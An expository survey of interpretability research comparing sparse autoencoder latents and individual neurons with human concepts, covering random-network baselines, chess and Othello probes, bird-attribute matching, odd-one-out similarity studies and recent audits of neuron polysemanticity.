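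Whether a latent matches a human concept depends on when it fires, so the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline. On probing, it had just over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and about 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7. Training therefore improves the match, but a fair amount of the match occurs without any learned firing pattern. Korznikov and colleagues give the number of latents as one reason. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept, and probing picks out the best one.

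Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the same baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each measure. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) shows why this is useful. The study used an SAE to detect the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, and detection worked just as well when random directions replaced the encoder. The paper therefore does not present successful detection as evidence about the SAE's latents.

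### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on randomised versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word-pieces when they enter the network, and randomised the rest. A third version was the model before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise for every word-piece, so the same word-piece had a different input each time it appeared.

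They described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked word-pieces. For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and randomised networks.

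A random network has not learned any concepts, so the good scores must come from something else. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations but do not determine which matters more.

One is that the text already has the structure that SAEs look for, and a random network preserves it. Suppose the inputs are sums of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of the features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

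Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same features with new directions. An SAE could recover them without the network having done anything useful. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, but in a small example Heap and colleagues found that the structure survived those as well.

The other explanation is that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random MLP. SAEs could reconstruct the output with almost as few active latents as when the input had planted features. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

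If the first explanation is right, a latent in a random network could match the word "nature" almost perfectly. The category would exist in the text, but the network would not have learned to use it. This is a clear case of an imposed category, which cannot be detected with a description score.

### Equal averages, different latents

Two networks can have similar average scores even if their latents are different. Suppose every latent in a random network responds to one word and scores 0.8. A trained network could have the same average if half its latents responded to single words and scored 0.95, while the other half tracked something harder to describe and scored 0.65.

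Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about these results, gave nearly the same explanation. A description such as "fires on this word" is easy to write and test. One comment quoted the results of a control experiment that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer network with random weights. Many of the network's latents responded to single word-pieces such as "span" and "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of words alone does.

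Heap and colleagues found a similar difference when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different word-pieces. Entropy is 0 if a latent fires on only one word-piece and 3 bits if its activity is divided evenly among eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised networks, it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. They therefore call for measures of how abstract latents are and for routine comparisons with randomised networks. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

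Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. It was consistently high in the noise control, where latents fired on unrelated words. It would be 0 for a latent that fired on "bank" only when the word meant the side of a river, even though recognizing that sense requires context.

A different measure does separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in a network's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Three untrained models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and their trained versions scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the signal that remained in the untrained models to similarities between word embeddings that survive random weights. So the results of Heap and colleagues are evidence against particular scores, but much weaker evidence against the idea that training produces interpretable parts.

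### Networks that play board games

Board games are a test case between planted features and ordinary text. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The networks received only lists of moves, but researchers can calculate the board position after every move. This gives exact labels for hundreds of concepts, such as "there is a knight on f3".

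Their coverage score is the best F1 that any latent achieves for each concept, averaged over the concepts. Their reconstruction score measures how well someone could fill in the whole board using only latents that were right at least 95% of the time on other games.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
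| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here the random networks fail badly. A likely reason is that no single word-piece contains the position of a knight, so a network has to compute it from the moves, whereas a latent for the word "nature" needs only the word itself. Heap and colleagues add that meaningful concepts tend to be rare in text, which suits a method that looks for sparse structure, but useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

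Even these scores can reflect simpler cues. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that when the reconstruction score for the chess network included pieces on their starting squares, it was already 0.52 at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board. One can often guess which pieces are still on their starting squares without following the game.

The gap between the two scores for the trained networks suggests that individual latents often cover only part of a concept. A latent that fires only on one common arrangement with a knight on f3 has high precision but low recall, so it adds little to coverage. Several such latents together can still be used to locate the knight in most games. The probes show that the networks had nearly all of this information and that the SAEs missed some of it.

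Karvonen and colleagues also found latents for strategic ideas, including one for moves that block a check by creating a pin, wherever on the board this happened. The network had seen only moves, yet it represented something chess players have a word for. Some of its categories differed from the ones a person would list first. The latents typically represented pieces relative to the player whose turn it was, as in "my king is pinned", rather than by colour, as in "the white king is pinned". If the researchers had mixed both players' turns and labelled the pieces by colour, a latent that tracked "my king" perfectly would have looked like a poor match for either king. They avoided this problem by using only positions just before White's move.

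## Comparisons of learned parts with concepts marked or judged by people

The chess and Othello labels were exact because a program could compute them from the moves. For photographs and ordinary text, people have to decide which concepts apply. Network Dissection (2017) compared the units of vision networks with concepts that people had labelled in images. TCAV (2018) tested whether a labelled concept's direction affects a network's predictions. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes both as tests for fixed, human-labelled concepts. Neither can find a concept missing from the researcher's list.

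### Matching latents to marked attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used human labels only to judge the finished decomposition. They trained four types of SAE, with between 128 and 4,096 latents, on the outputs of two image models: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They compared the latents with 312 attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and with 80 kinds of object in photographs of everyday scenes.

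The simplest comparison takes the single latent with the highest F1 for each attribute. This penalises an SAE that has split a concept over several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also matched attributes to groups of latents. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. List all the images that have the attribute. At first, all of them are uncovered.
2. Find the latent that best fits the uncovered images, using a version of F1 that gives extra weight to precision.
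3. Add this latent to the group, and count every image on which it fires as covered. The group is active on an image if any of its latents fires.
4. Repeat until a new latent no longer raises the group's F1 for the attribute, or until the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

Precision gets extra weight because later latents can cover images that the first one missed but cannot undo its false alarms.

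In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bird photographs, 100 show a striped belly. An SAE has split the concept "striped belly" by species, and no two of the latents below fire on the same photograph.

| Latent considered | Photos it fires on | Striped bellies among them | Group F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped sparrows | 60 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Striped owls | 40 | 30 | 0.90 |
| Assorted brown birds | 20 | 5 | 0.86 |

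The algorithm keeps the first two latents and rejects the third, which would cover five more striped bellies but add 15 false alarms. The pair scores 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the best single latent.

Klotz and colleagues illustrate the need for groups with a different split, in which the concept of a striped belly is divided between one latent that responds to stripes and another that responds to the belly. Their algorithm cannot combine these two latents to match the concept, because it joins latents with "or" and a striped belly requires both. Suppose the stripe latent fires on 300 photographs and the belly latent on 500, and both fire on all 100 photographs of striped bellies. The stripe latent has an F1 of 0.50. Once the algorithm has chosen it, every striped belly is covered, so the search ends.

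Requiring both latents to fire would help, but both could still fire on a bird with a plain belly and striped wings. If 50 of the 150 photographs on which both fired showed such birds, the F1 would be 0.80. The two latents indicate that there are stripes and that there is a belly, but not that the stripes are on the belly. Similarly, for a real attribute, orange upperparts, three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents showed birds that were orange underneath. A low score can therefore mean that the SAE has lost part of a concept, or that the concept is a combination the algorithm cannot assemble.

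Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did for all four types of SAE. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group in one SAE, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Linear probes trained on the same labels did even better, so the image models' outputs contained information about the attributes that the SAEs did not isolate.

Chance also contributes to these scores. An untrained SAE with random weights matched the labels better when it had more latents, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score. With groups of up to ten latents, one type, the Matryoshka SAE, kept an advantage on everyday scenes of 0.34 with 256 latents and 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten best individual latents instead gave 0.08 and 0.16, because their false alarms accumulated.

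Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained ones. Some other measures don't show such a clear difference. For example, a widely used monosemanticity score, based on how similar a latent's images are to one another, barely changed when random activations replaced the SAE's. However, the untrained SAEs received outputs from trained image models, so the comparison shows that training the SAE improves the match, but not how much of the match depends on what the image model learned.

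### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the concept. One latent matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on four photographs related to tennis, one of which had no visible ball.

To separate concepts from their usual surroundings, Klotz and colleagues had an image-editing model make pairs of photographs that differed in one attribute. They used 2,933 pairs of birds, in which, for example, a solid breast became spotted, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, in which one kind of object disappeared. The score for the birds is

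score = change in activity for the added attribute − change in activity for the removed attribute

where "activity" is the share of images on which the matched group is active. Suppose the "spotted" group is active on 10% of the original photographs and 70% of the edited ones, while the "solid" group falls from 80% to 30%. The score is 0.6 − (−0.5), or 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. For the everyday scenes, which involve only removals, the maximum is 1. A latent that tracks tennis would gain little here, because the court and the racket are still there after the ball has gone.

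Both untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero. This is good evidence that some trained latents respond to the marked attributes themselves.

Adding latents did not always improve this score, even when it improved the match with the labels. For Top-K SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four types matched labels better as they grew but eventually responded less correctly to removals. A researcher who chose an SAE by label scores alone could therefore pick one that tracks context more and the intended concepts less.

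The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on its outputs for birds responded best at the largest sizes. Too little data may also explain some of the trouble with birds. For two SAE types, reconstruction errors on new bird photographs rose as the number of latents grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Even their largest SAEs are small compared with those for language models, so the best size here is weak evidence of the best size elsewhere.

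The edits were imperfect, and in a blind check people rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter. Groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left unchanged also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it means an active group is not a very reliable sign that its concept is present.

### A shovel and a yellow shovel

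Groups of latents chosen to fit a label may behave differently from the full set active on an input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied these full sets in language models. If each latent stands for a property, words with similar meanings should activate similar sets, and adding a property to a phrase should add latents without removing many.

They first compared the sets of active latents with classic psychology data in which people had sorted things into categories and rated how typical each one was (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin). They measured the similarity of two words as the intersection over union of their active latents, then clustered the words by similarity. The clusters matched human categories no better than clusters based on the model's ordinary activations. Within categories, the overlap between a member's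 active latents and those of the category word had almost no correlation with the human typicality ratings.

Even if people can describe many individual latents, the whole set may not reproduce human judgments of similarity. One possible reason is that overlap gives every latent equal weight. A latent for punctuation or sentence position counts as much as one for wings, although people would ignore it when comparing birds. The word embeddings and ordinary activations also did not reproduce typicality, so the SAE's mismatch may come from the model itself.

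The second experiment used sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so Bolik and colleagues expected most of the latents active on "shovel" to stay active. They built 200 such sequences, each adding as many as five adjectives for properties like colour, size and condition, and looked only at the latents active on the noun.

Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone, and adding more adjectives switched off more of them. The main results come from a small model with 270 million parameters, but models with up to 27 billion showed broadly similar trends.

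Some of the missing latents had been active in earlier layers. For middle layers, Bolik and colleagues detected roughly 60% of them by applying the SAE to activations from earlier layers. The model may have used this information and then stopped representing it at the noun. Absorption, where a specific latent replaces a general one, probably explains only part of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way.

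Whether the losses are errors depends on what the latents represent. "A noun directly after *a*" is also a human concept, and a latent for it should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words. The model also has to predict what comes next, and the likely continuations may differ between the two phrases. Bolik and colleagues did not ask people how much an adjective changes a concept, so the stability they expect is their own assumption. The experiment is better evidence about descriptions of latents, because if someone labels a latent "shovel" after seeing only plain shovels, the label may fail on yellow ones.

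### Training latents on human labels

One response to poor matches is to train latents to fit chosen concepts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 in *AlignSAE*, using questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question concerned one of six relations, such as birth city, employer or university.

They measured how widely an ordinary SAE spread each relation over its latents. For a relation c, let Bₖ be latent k's share of the total activation on questions about c. The effective number of latents is

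effective number = exp(−Σ Bₖ ln Bₖ)

The effective number of latents is 1 if a single latent has all the activation, and 100 if 100 latents share it equally. For each relation, the ordinary SAE had an effective number in the hundreds to thousands, depending on the layer.

The relations are probably less fragmented than that figure suggests, because it includes every latent active on a birth-city question, even one that fires on all questions about people. A latent for question marks would count towards all six relations.

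AlignSAE adds a second stage, which uses the labels, to ordinary SAE training. It reserves one latent for each of the six relations and leaves 10,000 others free. The second stage rewards a reserved latent for being the most active of the six when its relation appears. It also penalises correlations between reserved and free latents, and trains the reserved latents to carry enough information to predict the answer.

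At the best layer, the correct reserved latent was the most active on every held-out test question, and on 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. The effective number fell to about 1, but part of this contrast with the ordinary SAE comes from the definition. Yang and colleagues define the new figure over the six reserved latents alone, so it could never exceed six, however much the 10,000 free ones contributed.

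Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one match results from training on labels and does not necessarily reflect how the model organises its knowledge. In that sense, AlignSAE deliberately imposes human categories, which can be useful. Someone who wants to monitor or change six known relations may prefer six dependable controls to thousands of latents of uncertain meaning. Adding the direction for a relation other than the one asked about made GPT-2 give the other relation's correct answer in 85% of tests. For example, it named a person's university when asked for their birth date.

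Training with labels works only if the activations contain the relevant information. At the first layer, the same method picked the right latent on only 24% of test questions, compared with about 17% by chance. The success at later layers shows that GPT-2 had computed which relation the question was about, in a form that was easy to read. As with a probe, this does not show that GPT-2 itself uses exactly one variable per relation.

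In a control experiment without the penalty on correlations, the right reserved latent was still the most active on 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording, but swapping relations succeeded in only 5% of tests. A latent can therefore be a fair indicator of a concept even when it is a poor means of changing it. The task also favoured a clean match, since Yang and colleagues had first fine-tuned GPT-2 on data built from these same six relations. A concept like sarcasm has less definite boundaries than these relations, and people would disagree about many of the labels.

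### What a list of labels leaves out

Klotz and colleagues' tests on birds match each of 312 attributes with a group of at most three latents, so at most 936 latents can be matched. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, at least 3,160 therefore have no effect on the score. The researchers suspect that some unmatched latents capture backgrounds or low-level visual properties that the image model uses.

A longer list of concepts could show that some of these latents track familiar ones, but we cannot tell from failed comparisons whether a latent is a jumble of unrelated things or a concept that the network uses and people don't. The labels also limit how detailed the comparison can be. If people mark birds' bellies only as "striped" or "plain", a latent that responds to wide stripes but not narrow ones will look like an incomplete detector of stripes.

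Mistakes in the labels can also make a good latent look worse than it is. Some photographs that activated latents matched to striped breasts did show stripes but weren't labeled that way in the dataset. A listed concept may also have too few examples. Few birds have purple underparts, and none of the four top-activating photographs for that attribute showed them.

### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can avoid a fixed list of concepts by asking people which things are similar and working out the concepts from their answers. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. Several studies use a public collection of 4.7 million such choices about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

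To find the dimensions behind the choices, researchers give each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The model then predicts that people will pair objects i and j, leaving out k, with probability

exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Training adjusts the numbers to predict the choices while keeping most of the numbers near zero. No one specifies the dimensions in advance, and people name them only after training.

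For example, suppose a banana scores 1.5 for food and 0.5 for yellowness, an apple scores 1.5 for food, and a yellow taxi scores 1.5 for vehicles and 0.5 for yellowness. The banana and apple have a similarity of 2.25, the banana and taxi 0.25, and the apple and taxi 0. The model gives the taxi an 81% chance of being the odd one out. If the food scores fell to 0.8 and the yellowness scores rose to 1.8, the apple would have a 90% chance of being the odd one out. Two systems with the same concepts can therefore choose differently because they weight those concepts differently.

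*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that people make the same choice as each other on about 67% of triplets, where guessing would give 33%. A network that agreed with people on 60% of triplets would therefore be close to the practical limit.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares people with VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. For each set of three images, the researchers found the two with the most similar activations near the end of the network and treated the third as the network's choice of odd one out. They obtained 70 dimensions for VGG-16 and 68 for people.

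Many of the network's dimensions had recognisable themes, such as food, technology, roundness or the colour green. But raters judged most human dimensions to be about meaning, and more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of meaning and appearance. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

Across all pairs of objects, the similarities derived from people and from VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.55. The most closely matched individual dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations for the rest declined gradually. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Another seemed to represent string but also included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

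These mismatches matter because the network's dimensions had passed several common interpretability checks: heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the images, images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label, and changing colours or shapes mostly had the expected effect. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the differences only by looking for objects that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

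### When the model answers the questions

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to two early models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. ChatGPT received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini received the photographs. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged, and the researchers derived 66 dimensions for each model.

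Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This is substantial overlap, but the threshold is low. Two dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, so many of these pairs may differ as much as the two "animal" dimensions did.

The differences were the reverse of those in VGG-16. People had dimensions for red, white, black, tubes and grids that the models lacked. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats, which people tended to group into broader categories. ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising, since its descriptions of the objects often did not mention colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit for about 4,442 word concepts. Models trained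 without sensory experience reproduced many features of human concepts, but not those tied to the senses and movement.

VGG-16 learned from labelled photographs and ChatGPT mainly from text, so the two biases suggest that training data affects which human distinctions a model weights most. The biases also make a single score for "human-likeness" hard to interpret, because two models could agree with people equally often even if one mostly matches their judgments about shape and the other their judgments about purpose.

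A model's answers to questions are also indirect evidence about its parts. Du and colleagues compared answers with activations in two open models, using 48 objects. The similarities between objects based on answers and those based on activations had a correlation of 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text. Qwen2-VL's answers also resembled human judgments much more than its activations did (correlations of 0.70 and 0.42). For Llama, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.49).

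A model could give human-like answers because it has learned what people say about objects, even if its activations group the objects differently. However, the Qwen2-VL activations came only from the part that processes images, and activations from its language layers may have matched the answers more closely. Dimensions derived from answers show which human distinctions a model can apply when asked, but not whether an SAE or any other decomposition would find a matching part inside it.

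### Shared dimensions and dimensions without names

Mahner, Roth and colleagues used activations to compare 162 vision models. They split each model's similarities between images into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. They asked people recruited online whether each dimension in a sample of 1,059 reflected meaning, appearance, both or neither.

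People found neither in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared ones. The more shared half also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with 42% accuracy against 37% for the less shared half. This supports the idea that different networks tend to converge on distinctions people recognise, at least for photographs of objects.

The dimensions without names may still be important. Mahner, Roth and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities between images. The loss was almost unrelated to how widely other models shared the removed dimension. A researcher who kept only the nameable dimensions would therefore lose a good deal of information about how a model arranges the images.

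The unnamed dimensions may still match familiar concepts. Raters judged them from images alone, and a dimension might track something that is hard to see in a few photographs. The method also allows only 50 non-negative dimensions per model, so it could mix several familiar concepts into one dimension if the model stores them as overlapping directions. Removing a dimension from a table of similarities does not show whether the network uses it to classify anything.

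## Audits of single neurons in large language models

Unlike SAE latents, neurons are part of the network itself, so studying them requires no reconstruction that could lose information. Researchers largely stopped studying neurons because so few seemed to make sense. In 2026 several groups re-examined them with better tools, mostly in newer models, and concluded that people can describe what most neurons do.

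### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Bricken and colleagues (Anthropic, 2023) wrote that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not "a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recounts two audits from 2023. In one, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The other audit, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, automated neuron descriptions and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

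Shone and Dunlap list two further reasons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once.

The low scores in the two audits could mean that individual neurons responded to a mix of unrelated things, or that the people and tools describing them did so poorly. The audits alone could not show which was true.

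### What a gated neuron computes

Many current language models use gated neurons. If x is the list of numbers that a neuron reads from the residual stream, the neuron computes

gate = g · x

up = u · x

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and adds its activation times w to the stream. The vectors g, u and w are fixed once training ends. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the gate is open when g · x is positive and nearly shut when it is negative. These are some example values:

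| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

With the gate open, the sign of "up" determines the sign of the activation. A neuron can therefore do two opposite things. At its positive pole it adds w to the stream, and at its negative pole it adds −w. The text affects only the sign and the amount. For this reason Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.)

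According to Shone and Dunlap, the gate of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w, where w is its output vector. Translating w into words without checking the sign would therefore describe the opposite of what the neuron does.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped make the cat-and-car neuron a famous example of a polysemantic neuron, but has since argued that researchers misread it. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the neuron.

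Researchers had studied such neurons by generating images that activated them as strongly as possible. Cats and dogs are so common in the network's training data that whiskers and fur could appear in these images even if the neuron did not depend on them. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the neuron more like real photographs do, and also looked at what made its activation negative. V-shaped outlines, including flames, jets of water from a fireboat and the pointed faces of foxes, made the activation positive, while round things made it negative.

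Almost any two objects have something in common, so a shared property found after the fact would be weak evidence. The flames and the fireboat strengthen the case because they are neither cats nor cars, yet "V shape" predicts that they will activate the neuron. Another useful test would be a cat curled up in a ball, which should not activate it. If the new description is right, the neuron did match a human concept, and researchers missed the match because they were looking for names of objects instead of shapes.

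Cammarata also revisits a circuit from 2020, the original example of superposition, that seemed to hide information about cars among unrelated dog neurons. The team traced the circuit and cut connections in it. Cammarata reports that the supposed dog neurons responded to symmetrical objects facing the camera, and that later layers passed this signal to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata found nothing in the network that read out the supposedly hidden combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

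These two cases do not show how networks generally behave when they have too few neurons. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small ones used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind. Under superposition, the small networks should instead have packed unrelated features into the same neurons. In a more extreme test that 高 describes, the team cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one combined ten detectors for curves at different angles.

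The ten-neuron result is less surprising than it looks. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, superposition appeared only when features were rare. Curves occur in most photographs, so the superposition hypothesis does not clearly predict that a network would use the same neurons for curves and unrelated things. The result across sizes is better evidence because it includes categories as specific as types of car.

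Cammarata also found that improving the architecture, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. But a match with human concepts is most likely in the last layer, because it feeds directly into a choice among categories that people defined. The match is real, since the network uses those categories, but it is due in large part to the labels.

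*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image network, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits, so both findings could be right, in which case the best unit of study depends on the architecture.

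### An audit of Qwen3-32B

In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure is for individual poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and so two jobs in total. Treating the poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects on the network, but someone who studied such a neuron as a whole might have called it polysemantic.

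The models, tools, unit of counting and standard for success all changed between the audits, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much clearer networks have become. Applying the 2026 procedure to the models from 2023 would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but the letters and meanings of "iy" and "do it yourself" do not explain on their own why one neuron detects both.

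Recursive generalisation differs from superposition in that each feature a neuron adds is related to something it already detected. Superposition only requires the features sharing a neuron to be rare enough not to interfere, so many other combinations would have worked. Copies of the network saved during training can help to distinguish the two, by showing whether the neuron began responding to "iy" first, then "diy", then "do it yourself".

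Without that history, the explanation can be too easy, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Researchers could check for this by asking judges whether two jobs are related, without telling them whether the jobs come from the same neuron or from two neurons picked at random. If the judges found a connection in most of the random pairs too, finding one within a neuron would be weak evidence that its jobs are related.

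Even a well-documented chain explains only how a neuron came to respond to several things. People have a concept for each of those things, such as the abbreviation "DIY", but not for the whole group.

### What counts as one thing

Cammarata says that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines from the same era.

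Suppose an audit collects 1,000 passages that activate a neuron of this kind, and says that the neuron has one job if at least 90% of the passages fit a single description. These hypothetical figures show the share that fits each description:

| Description | Strongest 200 | Strongest 500 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 98% | 52% | 28% |
| Sea voyages | 100% | 92% | 66% |
| Sea voyages or steam technology | 100% | 100% | 86% |

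Whether the neuron passes depends on the description and on how many passages the audit considers. With the description "the *Titanic*", it passes only if the audit considers just the 200 strongest passages. With "sea voyages", it also passes at 500. At 1,000, it fails with all three descriptions.

Broader descriptions do better in this audit because it measures only precision. "Sea voyages" could have very low recall despite its 92%.

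Human categories can affect how many jobs an auditor counts, as well as how the auditor describes them. A historian who thinks in terms of "the age of steam" might see one job where someone else sees three. Cammarata gives the example of similar idioms in two languages, which an auditor could treat as one thing or two. An audit's finding that 90% of poles have one job therefore partly reflects which things people already group together.

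Mistakes in analysis can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. An automated tool listed several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it had checked only the text before the activation.

Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little, and included one because early readers wanted a rough number. In closer checks of small samples, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. A neuron with three related functions would also count, so this doesn't mean that 97% had a single function.

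Researchers also disagree about what it means for a part to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) finds five standards in use:

- the part fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- a short description captures its behaviour
- it plays one causal role in the network
- nobody can split it into smaller components

A part can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the inputs of the "John" neuron look incoherent, but its effect has a short description, "adds John". The paper argues that a part has to meet only two conditions to have a single meaning: it must correspond to one variable that affects the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Under this definition, whether a part has a single meaning depends less on vocabulary, but someone still has to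 choose the level of detail.

### From what triggers a neuron to what it does

Tigges and colleagues address this problem by sorting a neuron's activations by their role in the network, treating similarity between the texts as secondary. They trace which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons it affects, then group activations with similar connections. They call each group a mode.

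In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, the Colorado neuron has a rare mode in which it responds to "tornado".

Sorting activations by their connections leaves less room for people to impose categories, since the network's wiring determines which activations go together. Passages that look unrelated could belong to the same mode. But the method needs a rule for how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. A stricter rule would produce more modes, so researchers still have to choose a level of detail, though that choice no longer depends on which concepts people have words for.

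Shone and Dunlap focus on each neuron's output, which is always a multiple of a fixed vector w. They use the Jacobian lens to find which words w or −w promotes, then check whether those words belong together. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This could explain why older studies found so many polysemantic neurons. A neuron might respond to many different situations in which the same addition is useful. For example, one neuron can supply the name "John" when a model needs it in a question about software and in a question about the Bible.

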